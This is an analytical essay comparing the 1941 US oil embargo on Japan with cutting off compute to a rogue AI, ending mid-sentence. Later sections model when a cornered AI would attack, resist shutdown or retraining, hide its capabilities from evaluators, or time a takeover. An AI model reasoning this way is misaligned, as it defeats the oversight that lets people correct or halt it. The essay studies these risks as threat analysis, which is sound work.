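# Where the 1941 Japan precedent fails as a model of a cornered rogue AI

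## The 1941 oil embargo and the comparison with a rogue AI

In July 1941 the American government froze Japanese assets, and within weeks Japan could no longer buy the American oil that met most of its needs. That December Japan attacked the United States, a country with about ten times its industrial capacity. Historians still argue about how the freeze led to the attack. On the simplest account, Japan was running out of the oil its navy needed, its leaders would not accept the terms for getting more, and they went to war while they still had enough to fight with.

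The episode suggests a warning about artificial intelligence. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and they tried to stop it by cutting off the computers it runs on, they might provoke the attack they were trying to prevent. Whether that warning holds depends on how closely the system's position would resemble Japan's, and on what happened in 1941, which is less settled than the simple account implies.

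### Japan's dependence on American oil

Japan took Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931, and in 1937 it moved against the rest of the country. Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, that the Japanese military neither expected nor wanted a full-scale war there. But the fighting grew into one, and by 1941 Japan had well over a million men in China and no settlement in sight. Maechling explains in *Pearl Harbor 1941* that Japan was expanding to build an Asian economic bloc that would supply it with raw materials and shield it from the outside world. Meanwhile, the war consumed fuel, and Japan had almost none of its own.

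Japan got most of its oil from the United States. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a study for the US Army War College, puts the American share at about 80 percent of Japan's requirements. *From a Japanese Asset Freeze to a De Facto Japanese Embargo* (Ahn [안], 2024) cites two somewhat lower estimates, one of 73 percent of total demand in 1938 and another of 71 percent of imports. The only other convenient source large enough to matter was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. In September 1940 Japan asked the colonial government there for 22 million barrels a year, roughly what it was getting from the United States. After months of negotiation, the Dutch granted 14.5 million, with escape clauses.

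The United States opposed Japan's war in China and restricted exports of aviation fuel and some scrap metal in July 1940, all scrap iron in September, and iron ore, steel and copper over the winter. Japan's alliance with Germany and Italy, signed that September, hardened American opinion further. But the United States deliberately kept allowing sales of ordinary oil to Japan. Even the ban on aviation fuel covered only petrol of 87 octane or more, so Japan bought lower-octane petrol instead. Ahn reports that these purchases ran at five times their 1939 average in the seven months from July 1940.

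American officials held back from cutting off Japan's oil because they expected that to start a war. Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, had warned in 1939 that Japan would probably respond by sending its fleet to take the Dutch East Indies. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, written at the end of July 1941, set out the State Department's reasoning over the previous two years. The department had thought an embargo would tend to push Japan into using force against British or Dutch possessions, which might in turn draw in the United States. It did not expect Japan to respond by attacking the United States itself, as Japan did that December.

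### From Indochina to the embargo

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, Japan's leaders disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted to join the war and attack the Soviet Far East. Others wanted to advance south, towards the oil, rubber and tin of the European colonies. The prime minister, Prince Konoye, preferred an understanding with the United States. An Imperial Conference settled the matter on 2 July. At these formal meetings, the Emperor sanctioned what the cabinet and the chiefs of staff had already worked out. The approved policy was to continue talks with Washington while advancing south, and to "not be deterred" by the possibility of war with Britain and America.

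Japan's first step south was to occupy the southern half of Indochina, a French colony whose bases lay within reach of Singapore, the Philippines and the Indies. On 24 July President Roosevelt offered Japan equal access to Indochina's raw materials if it would leave the colony neutral. Sumner Welles, the Under Secretary of State, was running the State Department while Secretary Cordell Hull was away. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)*, Welles (1941) noted that Roosevelt reminded the Japanese ambassador, Admiral Nomura, the same day that America had let oil go to Japan for more than two years. The offer did not stop Japanese troops from moving in, and on 26 July Roosevelt froze all Japanese assets in the United States.

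The freeze on assets turned into a ban on oil, though it did not begin as one. After the freeze, a Japanese importer needed a licence to export the oil and the release of frozen dollars to pay for it. The Foreign Funds Control Committee, a small group of officials from the State, Treasury and Justice departments, decided whether to release the dollars. Roosevelt had told his cabinet on 18 July that he opposed stopping the oil, because Japan would then attack the Indies and the war would spread across the Pacific. A few days later he said he wanted a noose around Japan's neck that he could jerk now and then. He declined to exempt oil from the freeze, but told officials that they could change the policy under it from day to day.

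On 29 July Dean Acheson, the State Department's representative on the committee, told his colleagues that Welles wanted no action on Japanese applications for the next week. George Luthringer, a State Department economist, then drew up a timetable of two weeks without trade, while Washington watched how Japan reacted, followed by two months in which Japan could sell silk and buy a limited amount of oil with the proceeds. On 31 July Welles asked the President to settle the policy. In his letter, *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*, he proposed letting Japan keep buying lower-grade oil up to the amounts of 1935–36. He also mentioned that the committee was, for the time being, holding all applications without acting on them. Roosevelt approved with the note "SW OK. FDR".

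The limited trade never started. According to a note attached to a telegram by Welles (1941), the State Department reported on 11 August that it had issued export licences for some petroleum products, on condition that the Treasury also licensed the transaction, but the money stayed frozen. On 16 August Acheson reported to Welles that Japan had applied for about $2.1 million of oil, that the government had licensed $180,000 of it, and that his committee was blocking even this by refusing to release the funds. Britain and the Dutch had also frozen Japanese assets and stopped their own sales, and in late September the US government formally asked both to continue the stoppage. By then Japan had no large source of oil left to buy from.

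Ahn thinks the quiet of those first weeks encouraged the Americans to continue. Japan did not attack, and in early August it proposed a meeting between Konoye and Roosevelt, which looked like a sign that the pressure was working without provoking Japan. Ahn is inferring what officials thought, but the inference is plausible. If they did read it that way, they misread Tokyo. Morton shows that by mid-August the Japanese army and navy had agreed on a strategy for attacking the Philippines and Malaya simultaneously and then converging on the Indies.

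### From the embargo to Pearl Harbor

The freeze surprised the Japanese government and set off a review of whether the country could fight. Japan's oil stocks would last perhaps two years. Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in the time available. He at first advised leaving the German alliance and coming to terms with America, but the army disagreed.

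On 6 September a second Imperial Conference combined the two positions and set a deadline. Talks would continue, but the forces would be ready for war by the end of October, and if there was no reasonable hope of a settlement by early October, the government would decide for war. Less than a week later the War Minister, General Tojo, told students to economise because of the embargo, in an address held by JACAR, the Japanese archive for Asian historical records. The talks made no progress, chiefly because the United States wanted Japanese troops out of China and the army refused to withdraw them. Konoye resigned in mid-October, and Tojo replaced him.

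The conference of 5 November approved two last offers to Washington and a deadline of 25 November, later moved to the 29th, after which Japan would go to war. Hull rejected the second offer on 26 November and repeated the demand that Japan withdraw from China and Indochina. The carriers bound for Hawaii sailed that day, before the Japanese government had read his reply. On 1 December the last of the four conferences voted unanimously for war.

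Japan wanted Malaya, the Philippines and above all the oil of the Dutch East Indies, not Hawaii. Record describes the raid on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor as a flanking operation in support of that conquest. Admiral Yamamoto, who conceived the raid, wanted the fleet out of action for at least six months while the army took the south. No Japanese plan aimed at invading or defeating the United States. The planners hoped to seize the territory they needed, fortify a ring of islands around it, and wait for the Americans to decide that retaking it was not worth the effort.

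### What historians dispute

Writers often say that the embargo caused the war. Record quotes several of them, including the political scientist Bruce Russett, who held that Japan would not have attacked without the embargo. Record himself calls Japanese aggression the root cause and war "probably inevitable" by the end of 1941, but he also thinks Washington might well have avoided war by accepting some Japanese control in Manchuria and north China.

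Butow (1996), in *How Roosevelt Attacked Japan at Pearl Harbor* (the title mocks a thesis he rejects), argues that Japan's leaders chose war on their own. In his view, the freeze was a late response to years of provocation, and Roosevelt could find no way to stop Japan. Much in the chronology supports him. In December 1940, the Japanese army ordered divisions to begin training for the tropics. By January 1941, Yamamoto had his staff working on Pearl Harbor, and the War Ministry and the Foreign Office were printing military currency for use in the south. Leaders at the 2 July conference accepted the risk of war with America more than three weeks before the freeze.

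But accepting a risk of war is not the same as deciding to fight. On 2 July the Japanese government decided to take bases in Indochina and prepare for a possible war, but it had set no date, and its army and navy had not yet agreed on how to fight. The strategy and the October deadline both came after the oil stopped, and the men who set the deadline gave shrinking stocks as a reason for haste. Nor does the July decision show what Japan would have done if left alone, because a year of American restrictions had already given its leaders reason to fear worse. I think the evidence shows at most that the embargo did not create the plan to go south but did turn an open-ended risk into a war with a timetable. No document can settle whether Japan would have attacked the United States in 1942 or 1943 if oil had kept arriving.

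Whether the embargo caused the war or only fixed its date matters to anyone considering denial as a policy. If it caused the war, continued sales might have kept the peace; otherwise, they would have added to a future attacker's stockpile. Japan was certainly stockpiling. Ahn cites an American count of about 4.65 million barrels shipped in eleven weeks of spring 1941, more than in the previous eight months.

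Historians also disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to cut off the oil completely. The standard view is that he did not, and Ahn describes two versions of it. Irvine Anderson argued that the President's wishes got lost in the bureaucracy, while Jonathan Utley argued that Acheson imposed the embargo on his own initiative. Record largely follows Utley's version, and adds that Roosevelt found out in August and chose not to reverse the embargo, for reasons that remain unclear.

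Ahn argues that Roosevelt and Hull tacitly approved the oil cut-off. He finds it hard to believe that a president who expected a cut-off to start a Pacific war would let subordinates impose one by accident. Roosevelt had agreed to leave the daily decisions to the committee. On 2 August Hull remarked that Japan must have expected to lose its oil altogether, as "a deserved penalty" for Indochina. When Nomura complained to Roosevelt on 28 August that no oil was moving, Roosevelt replied that it could still go out under the quota, but did nothing to make that happen.

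This is good evidence that Roosevelt went along with the embargo, but weaker evidence that he planned it, since the policy he signed on 31 July allowed limited trade and described the halt as temporary. Either way, Japan faced a total cut-off that the United States had never announced and that Roosevelt still spoke of as a quota.

### What denial would mean for an AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own goals against its developers' will and outside their effective control. Like any trained model, it consists of weights, a file of learned numbers. Anyone with access to the file can copy and store it, but the AI does nothing until it runs on compute, meaning the chips, power and data-centre time needed to train or run it. Compute is therefore the closest equivalent to oil in the comparison with Japan.

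Resource denial means cutting an adversary off from something it cannot do without. The United States did this to Japan by withholding export licences and freezing its dollars. With a rogue AI, a cloud company could revoke its access to rented machines, banks could seize the accounts that pay for them, and data-centre operators could shut down the chips. Shutting down the chips works much faster than an oil embargo. Japan had full tanks when the oil stopped, whereas an AI stops running when its chips lose power, unless another copy is running elsewhere.

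The purpose of cutting off resources may also differ. Record argues that the embargo could never have worked as a deterrent and made sense only as a way to weaken Japan before a war that Washington already thought inevitable. People who shut down a rogue AI's chips would usually be trying to disable it, not to bargain with it. The 1941 danger arises when the cutoff is incomplete, so that the target loses its long-term prospects but can still act for a while.

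A party in that position is cornered, meaning that it faces a loss of resources that will end its ability to act and sees no way out that it finds acceptable. Its runway is the time it has left. It can submit, attack, or hold out, which means enduring the denial of resources without attacking or giving in. An attack is preventive when the attacker expects the balance of power to shift against it, and preemptive when the attacker believes the other side is about to strike. Writers on 1941 use the two words loosely (Butow calls Japan's plan preemptive), but Japan's war was preventive, because its planners treated an American first strike only as a contingency.

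### The comparison as an argument

The argument combines the history of 1941 with the question of how an AI might come into conflict with humans, and it rests on six premises.

1. The target is one actor with one position. It makes sense to ask what "Japan" or "the AI" will do when its supplies stop.
2. It cannot replace what its opponent denies it. Japan could not, once the British and Dutch had joined the Americans.
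3. It knows roughly when it will run out, and can therefore work out how long it can afford to wait.
4. Holding out is ruinous. On 30 November Konoye asked why Japan could not go on with broken economic relations but without war, and Tojo answered that this would mean "gradual impoverishment".
5. Submission is unacceptable. Tokyo would have had to give up its gains in China, and its leaders feared that further demands would follow. Political scientists call this kind of fear a commitment problem: a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting fails because one cannot trust the other to keep it later.
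6. Its only remaining move is open attack.

If all six premises hold, denial leads to an attack before the runway ends. If one fails, the result depends on which one. An AI that can find other compute has less reason to strike, but denial also does less to stop it. An AI with options other than open attack may be just as dangerous in a way that is harder to detect. Each premise therefore affects both how likely an attack is and how well denial works, and a change that improves one may worsen the other.

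Japan itself did not meet every condition on the list. Its leaders were divided until the last weeks, which fits poorly with the premise of a single actor. Morton thinks that attacking the United States at all was perhaps their major error, because America might have stayed out if they had struck only the British and Dutch colonies. They had another option but persuaded themselves that they did not. The argument would therefore also apply to an AI that wrongly believed it was cornered.

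The first of the five differences between Japan and an AI, domestic politics and honour, affects whether the target is a single actor and whether it could accept terms (premises 1 and 5). An AI's ability to copy itself and hide casts doubt on the claims that it cannot replace what it loses (premise 2) and cannot hold out (premise 4). Premise 3 depends on what the AI knows about its remaining resources. Premise 6 depends on covert action, in which the attacker hides its identity, whereas Pearl Harbor was a surprise attack in which Japan hid only the timing. Speed affects the whole sequence, which in 1941 took 134 days from the freeze to the first bombs.

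## Why a shrinking resource can make attack look rational

Japan's reasoning in 1941 was about oil, but most of it would apply to any resource a country was running out of. A party that believes a fight is coming anyway, and expects to be weaker next year, has a reason to fight now even if its chances are poor. An AI that was losing compute could reason the same way, provided that delay weakened its overall position as it did Japan's.

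### Preventive and preemptive attack

Japan's attack was preventive, not preemptive, and preventive attacks are harder to avert. An opponent can head off a preemptive attack by pulling its forces back, which calms fears of an imminent strike. To head off a preventive attack, it would have to promise not to grow stronger. Israel's 1981 air raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon to strike with. Record thinks the raid backfired by strengthening Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions and driving his programme underground.

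According to Record, a preventive war assumes that war is inevitable and that the trend is unfavourable. Japan's leaders were right about the trend. In late 1941 the Japanese navy had 70 percent of the tonnage of the American navy, including the American ships in the Atlantic. Based on the building programmes then under way, and excluding battle losses, the Japanese projected that this ratio would fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. In July 1940 Congress had voted to enlarge the American fleet by 70 percent, including 18 new aircraft carriers. On the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Japan had ten carriers in the Pacific and the United States had three.

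The same thing was happening in the air. Japan built 3,200 combat aircraft in 1941 and the United States 1,400. In 1944, Japan built 8,300 and the United States 37,500.

Record writes that the oil embargo drove Japan into the logic of preventive war, but the naval figures suggest a slightly different explanation. Congress voted for the ships a year before the freeze, so Japan's position at sea would have worsened even if the oil had kept flowing. The projected ratio, however, fell by only five points in the first year. Judging by ships alone, Japan could have waited until late 1942 and lost little. The embargo made waiting harmful, because the fleet would spend that year burning fuel that Japan could not replace.

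The assumption that war was inevitable is much weaker. Record, like Morton, thinks America might have stayed out of a war over British and Dutch colonies, although the Japanese navy insisted that war with Britain would mean war with America. In August 1941 the House of Representatives extended the military draft by only one vote. If Record and Morton are right, Japan's leaders reasoned soundly from a false premise.

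### Whether Japan made a rational choice

According to Record, the political scientist Scott Sagan considers the decision rational, though many people at the time and since have thought it mad. By rational, Sagan means that Japan's leaders consciously calculated which option best served a consistent set of values. They knew how much larger American industry was, and they debated for months between "two repugnant alternatives", a war against a much stronger country and the surrender of their empire. Between April and December 1941 they held 56 Liaison Conferences, working meetings of ministers and chiefs of staff, that dealt with the question of war.

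The case against Sagan starts with Admiral Yamamoto, who warned about two months before the Pearl Harbor raid that Japan must not start a war with so little chance of success. No one had a convincing account of how the war would end, either. In a paper for the 6 September conference, the military leadership admitted that an American surrender was close to impossible. They hoped that American public opinion would change, perhaps after early Japanese victories or the fall of Britain. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack, called it unreal to expect a much stronger country to accept heavy losses after a short struggle.

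Japan's leaders also calculated much less than 56 meetings would suggest. The army never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy, because it regarded a Pacific war as the navy's responsibility. Record finds that participants in the conferences avoided discussing defeat and its consequences. Many of them believed that Americans were too soft and too divided for a long war.

Most of these criticisms concern what the leaders believed, whereas Sagan asks whether they chose sensibly given their beliefs, so both sides could be right. But leaders who avoid discussing defeat leave out the most likely result of the war they are considering, which is a failure of calculation even by Sagan's standard. Sagan makes a good case that Japan did not rush into war thoughtlessly, but a weaker one that it weighed the options properly.

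Record thinks the argument over rationality is misconceived, since rational leaders can make terrible mistakes. He compares Japan with Churchill in 1940, who fought on with no means of beating Germany and only a hope that other countries would join him. They did, so few people call Churchill irrational. An AI that reasoned better than any Japanese admiral could still choose to attack, either because it misjudged its chances or because a bad gamble was its best option.

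### A simple model of when to attack

Some simple arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Count a successful attack as 1 and a failed one as 0. An attack at time *t* is then worth

S(t) × q(t)

where S is the chance that the party can still act at that time and q is the chance that an attack made then succeeds. Let H be the worth of holding out and Y the worth of submitting, both on the same scale from 0 to 1. For an AI, submitting would mean accepting shutdown or retraining. The party chooses whichever option is worth most.

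The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, for Japan or for any AI.

| Option | Japan in 1941 | An improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Attack in a year | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Hold out (H) | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Submit (Y) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Japan's chance of success halves in a year, a steeper fall than the naval ratio alone would justify, because q also has to reflect the shrinking fuel supply. Japan does best to attack at once, although it will probably lose. The AI starts with the same chance of success, but that chance doubles if it waits. Even with a one-in-five risk of losing the ability to act in the meantime, the AI does better to wait.

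This AI's best plan is still to attack, but later. That plan is only slightly better than holding out and never attacking. If the chance of still being able to act in a year dropped from 0.8 to 0.7, a later attack would be worth 0.28, and holding out would be better. How much holding out is worth depends largely on whether the AI can hide.

Suppose the AI's developers discover it and slowly start cutting off its compute. Its chance of still being able to act in a year falls to 0.4, and holding out becomes worth only 0.05. A later attack is now worth 0.16 and an immediate one is still worth 0.2, so the AI that had been willing to wait is now cornered and does best by attacking immediately. Suppose instead that the developers cut off most of its compute at once, so that its chance of success drops to 0.05 and stays there. Attacking is then worth less than submitting, so with these numbers only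 the slow cutoff provokes an attack.

The result also depends on how bad defeat is compared with submission. Admiral Nagano told the September conference that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or gave in. For someone who believes that, submission is no better than defeat, so any chance of success justifies war.

### Why the two sides do not strike a bargain

The table leaves out what the opponent might offer. War harms even the winner, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used this point to ask why wars happen at all, and his answer is known as the bargaining model of war.

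In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein explains the model with two sides, A and B, dividing a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot and the winner takes the rest. If A wins with probability *q*, A can expect q(1 − d) from a war and B can expect (1 − q)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, which is less than the whole pot. For example, if each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each can expect 0.4 from fighting. Both would therefore be better off with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

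Bargaining can break down in two main ways. The first is an information failure, in which the sides disagree about who would win. If A and B each put their own chance of victory at 70 percent, each expects 0.56 from war, so no division of a pot worth 1 can give both that much.

The second is a commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A would win a war 90 percent of the time this year but only 10 percent of the time next year. Each year there is a pot worth 1 to divide. The winner of a war this year takes both pots, less the fifth that war destroys, so A can expect 1.44 from fighting now. To keep the peace, B could offer A this year's entire pot. But next year B could expect 0.72 from a war, so it would leave A no more than 0.28. A therefore gets at most 1.28 from peace and does better by fighting now.

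War leaves both sides worse off than a binding deal would. If B could commit to giving A all of this year's pot and half of next year's, A would get 1.5 and B would get 0.5, whereas B can expect only 0.16 from a war. But B will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger.

Japan's leaders described their position in much the same way. A paper for the September conference warned that if Japan made concessions for a temporary peace, the United States would demand more once its military position was stronger. The two governments exchanged terms that autumn, but no agreement about China or Indochina would have stopped the United States from building warships.

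A settlement is harder still when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Goldstein gives the example of an AI that agrees to have an off-switch, which leaves it less able to resist the next demand. He adds that even limited permission for an AI to improve itself shifts power towards the AI. Oil was a source of power in 1941, since every barrel that America sold as a concession would have fuelled the navy it was trying to restrain. Compute is one too, so restoring part of a rogue AI's supply would be an awkward concession because it would strengthen the AI.

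### Goldstein on war between AI and humans

Goldstein applies the model to AIs that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humans. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would have almost no need to bargain with us. He argues that the AIs would need only enough coordination to fight, not a government of their own.

He expects information failures to be unusually common. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a test into its chance of winning a war, and no war of this kind has happened before. AIs and humans may also analyse the same evidence differently. Many people doubt that an AI could be a serious opponent, and someone who puts the human chance of victory near 100 percent will see no reason to offer terms.

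He also expects commitment problems, because AI systems keep getting more capable. They improve as developers train them with more data and compute, and may improve even faster once AIs do much of the research. He worries most about the sudden jumps in capability that sometimes occur. Fearon argued in a later paper that two sides can often adjust their bargain step by step if power shifts gradually, but not if it shifts all at once.

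Goldstein suggests reducing the danger by limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AIs from improving themselves. This would remove the cause of the power shift, but an AI that wanted to grow would see the limit as a serious loss, and he admits that there is no obvious compromise. He argues that two known causes of war would be stronger between AIs and humans than between states, but he does not estimate how likely a war would be. His argument seems right for the kind of AI he describes, but it applies less to an AI that is losing the means to run.

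### Which side is declining

Japan was the declining power in 1941. In Goldstein's account, humans are the declining power and AI is the rising one, which puts humanity in Japan's position. Humans would then be the ones to attack preventively, for example by cutting off an AI's compute. Goldstein notes that the rising side may foresee this and strike first, but that would be preemption, for which Pearl Harbor is a poor model.

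Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, also treats humans as the declining side. The paper examines whether humans and AI would stay on good terms simply because they need each other. In Mohseni's model, humans have leverage because the AI depends on things they supply and because they can hurt it if bargaining fails. An AI that doesn't care about humans will concede no more than this leverage is worth. For instance, if it could produce 70 percent of its output without human help and humans had no way to hurt it, it would give up at most 30 percent of the resources. Once it could produce everything by itself, it would have no reason to give up anything. Mohseni assumes, but does not claim to have proved, that AIs will become more independent as they become more capable.

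In the model, humans then get one chance to halt the AI's further development. They take it if they expect the next bargain to leave them worse off than the present one, even if both sides would prefer some later division of resources to a halt. A binding promise from the AI would solve the problem, so Mohseni recommends building ways to enforce such promises while humans can still call a halt. But the model assumes that a halt preserves the existing bargain and that the AI does not fight back, so it can't be used to predict whether a halt would provoke an attack.

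Mohseni shows another way a policy of halting AIs could go wrong. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew was highly capable. If highly capable AIs are not too common and the burden of hiding is small compared with what they gain by continuing, all of them hide their capability, including those that share human values. Humans then learn nothing from their evaluations when they most need to. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone.

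States can also fear decline. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would raise fears of a shift in power and could make states quicker to attack in a crisis. This is mainly a danger between states, but it could also affect denial, because a government afraid of falling behind may be reluctant to shut down its own AI.

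A particular AI system can fall behind even while AI in general improves every year. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument about an AI that is still in training and has secret goals of its own. Further training might change those goals. Its developers might also replace it with a newer model, or close the project for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. From the AI's point of view, any of these could be as bad as defeat. It would have to weigh how fast its chances of a successful takeover were improving against how fast the risk of being changed or discarded was growing. The first AI to attempt a takeover might therefore be weaker than people expect, and easier to stop.

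These risks lower S in the model above. An AI whose chance of success would double in a year should still attack now if it has less than an even chance of lasting the year with its goals intact. Denial would add to the pressure to attack, because a rogue AI that has lost access to new chips and cannot be retrained may stop improving while its developers build stronger models to use against it. That AI would be a declining power in much the same sense as Japan.

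Readers of the post raised good objections. One pointed out that an AI too weak to take over the world could still pursue its goals by trading with people, seeking legal rights or arguing openly for what it values. Another doubted that AIs will have fixed goals that they would fight to protect. A third thought that early systems might not be very rational about when to attack, so some would attack too soon and others would wait too long. The post's author largely accepted the first objection, agreeing that a takeover is much less attractive when it is unlikely to succeed. The argument is strongest for an AI that has a real chance of winning now and good reason to think it will soon lose that chance.

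### What a threatened AI would pay to avoid shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, tries to calculate when an AI would fight to avoid being shut down. The AI in his model earns one unit of reward for each time step it runs, and at every step humans have a probability *p* of shutting it down for good. At any point it can "confront" them, which means taking a one-time loss *C* and becoming permanently safe from shutdown. A reward one step from now is worth γ times as much to the AI as the same reward now, so a higher discount factor γ means a more patient AI.

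If the AI never confronts anyone, its expected reward is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it confronts humans immediately, it gets γ/(1 − γ) minus the cost. Confrontation therefore pays when

C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

For a patient AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown at each step, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25, or about 48.7, so the AI would give up more than 48 steps' worth of reward to remove that risk. A less patient AI, with γ = 0.9, would give up only about 3.7 steps' worth, even if its chance of shutdown was 10 percent a step. With γ = 0.5, an AI would not confront humans even if it lost no reward by doing so.

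Saklakov then argues that if an AI would lose nothing by confronting humans, no stable peace is possible, because humans will realise this and shut it down first. But in his model, humans can only trust the AI or shut it down, and the AI can only cooperate or fight, so neither can offer the other anything. In the bargaining model, a side that prefers war to its present situation may still accept a better offer. Saklakov's result therefore depends on ruling out offers.

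He also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose it succeeds with probability *q*, and an AI that fails is shut down at once. The patient AI's reward from confronting humans, before subtracting the cost, falls from 99 to 99*q*. With a 1 percent risk of shutdown at each step, it would need a better than 51 percent chance of success to attack, even at zero cost. In the original model, where success is certain, it would attack at any cost below about 48.7.

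The assumption that the risk of shutdown never changes matters just as much, because it makes every step look like the one before, so the AI should either attack immediately or never attack. When a supply is running out, the steps differ. If the AI was safe until a known date and certain to be shut down after that, it would do better to collect its reward and wait until the last moment to attack. Japan attacked before its oil ran out because its chances of success were falling too. An AI's chances might be rising, and Saklakov concedes in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made a takeover easier or more likely to succeed.

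Once his formula allows for an uncertain takeover, it does show how denial could provoke an attack. If the patient AI has a 20 percent chance of success, the figure used for Japan above, it has no reason to attack while its risk of shutdown is 1 percent a step. If humans begin to close in and that risk rises to 10 percent, it needs only a 9 percent chance of success to justify a costless attack, so it attacks. To prevent this, humans would have to push its chance of success below 9 percent while they raised the risk of shutdown.

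## Domestic politics, honour and room to back down

To choose between attacking and surrendering, someone has to decide how bad surrender would be. In Tokyo in 1941, the army, the navy, the civilian ministers and the Emperor disagreed about this, and those who thought a war with America was hopeless found it hard to say so. An AI would not have to appease generals and perhaps would have no pride to protect, so it might surrender in a situation where Japan chose to fight.

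### Rivalry inside the Japanese government

The historian Eri Hotta said in Carnegie Council's *Japan 1941* (2013), a public conversation about her book on the decision for war, that the Japanese army and navy were always fighting over budgets and that each had its own cliques. The two services also prepared for different enemies. The generals thought mainly about China and Russia, while the admirals knew the United States much better. According to Record, half of all naval officers ranked captain or above had served abroad, mostly in Britain or America.

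The admirals therefore had the best grounds for warning against the war, but they never did so clearly. Record reports that the army saw no need to worry about the problem as long as the navy did not say outright that it had no chance of winning. The navy had an obvious motive for keeping quiet, because admitting that it would lose to a particular enemy would weaken its case for funds to fight that enemy.

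This silence mattered on 12 October, when Konoye, the prime minister, called the key ministers to his home and argued for negotiating past the deadline. Morton writes that the Navy Minister would not commit himself. Tojo, the War Minister, refused because a deal would have required concessions in China. If the navy had backed Konoye, he might have isolated Tojo.

Rivalry between the army and navy also shaped the war plan. In August the army wanted to take Malaya first and bypass the American-ruled Philippines, hoping to delay America's entry into the war. The navy objected that American ships and aircraft in the Philippines would then threaten Japan's supply line. It wanted to start with the Philippines and advance step by step, but the army thought this would give the Allies time to strengthen Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. They agreed to attack Malaya and the Philippines at the same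 time, which dispersed their forces and was hard to coordinate. Morton says they chose this plan because it was the only one that reconciled their views. The compromise committed Japan to attacking American territory at the outset.

The war plan did not yet include an attack on Pearl Harbor. War games in September suggested that Admiral Yamamoto's raid could work, but many officers thought it too risky, since the American fleet might be out of port or might discover the approaching carriers. When Yamamoto could not persuade them, he offered to resign from the navy. Morton credits his success to this threat, his prestige and his argument that the southern advance depended on destroying the American fleet. The naval staff adopted his plan in mid-October. Although Yamamoto had warned against starting the war at all, the raid he pushed for did more than anything else to unite Americans behind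 fighting it.

Konoye had meanwhile run out of room to back down. Japan's leaders had worded the 6 September decision so that each side could read it its own way. Konoye apparently did not think it committed Japan to war if the talks failed, but Tojo did. Hotta thinks Konoye promised the military too much, letting it prepare for war because he expected a meeting with Roosevelt to make the preparations unnecessary. But Washington wanted the main disputes settled before any meeting. On 14 October Konoye urged Tojo to "give in for a time" over the troops in China. Tojo refused, demanded an end to the talks and sent word that night that the cabinet should resign.

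Senior officers were also under pressure from subordinates who pushed them into more extreme positions, a pattern Hotta describes as *gekokujō*. Young officers had attempted a coup in February 1936, and in 1941 military leaders still kept up a bold front, partly to save face and partly to appease such officers. The Emperor said after the war that he had not vetoed the decision to fight because he feared another coup. That explanation is convenient for him, and, as Hotta points out, it implies that he thought he could have vetoed it.

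### Honour as a motive

Admiral Nagano gave the plainest statement of honour as a reason for war. He told the September conference that if Japan faced ruin either way, it should fight, because surrender would mean "spiritual as well as physical ruin". On this view, surrender is worse than defeat, so a war can be worth fighting even with no chance of winning.

Record concludes that Japanese pride and the threat of economic destruction together determined Japan's decision to go to war. He cites Thucydides, who counted fear, honour and interest among the strongest motives, and thinks American officials gave too little weight to fear and honour. Dean Acheson, whose committee kept Japan's money frozen, said before Pearl Harbor that no rational Japanese could expect an attack on America to end in anything but disaster. The war did end in disaster for Japan, but Acheson had wrongly inferred that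 Japan would not attack.

Honour and interest are hard to separate here, partly because a speaker who wants a war for practical reasons may also find it useful to talk about honour. By December the war in China had left the army with 180,000 dead and 425,000 wounded. Withdrawing would have meant admitting that these losses had achieved nothing, but also giving up territory and resources that Japan's leaders believed they needed. They also feared that America would make further demands, which is the commitment problem again.

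The historian Cathal Nolan puts more weight on choice. In BU Today's *POV* (2016), he calls the war both preventable and unwinnable and says that Japan's leaders were trying to escape from a maze they had built themselves. Record writes that no self-respecting Japanese leader could have accepted the American terms. Konoye's appeal to Tojo counts against that claim, if only for a temporary retreat, because it shows that at least one leader was willing to compromise, though he could not persuade the army.

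### What the two governments offered

The American position rested on four principles that Secretary of State Hull had set out earlier in the talks: countries should respect each other's territory, stay out of each other's internal affairs, allow equal commercial opportunity, and change the status quo in the Pacific only by peaceful means. For Japan, this meant leaving China and Indochina.

Japan's minimum demands in September were almost the reverse. America and Britain were to stop helping China, close the Burma Road (China's supply route from the west), build no new bases in the Far East and resume trade with Japan. In return, Japan would not attack any country except China from Indochina, would leave it after a general peace, and would guarantee the neutrality of the Philippines.

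In November Japan made its last two offers:

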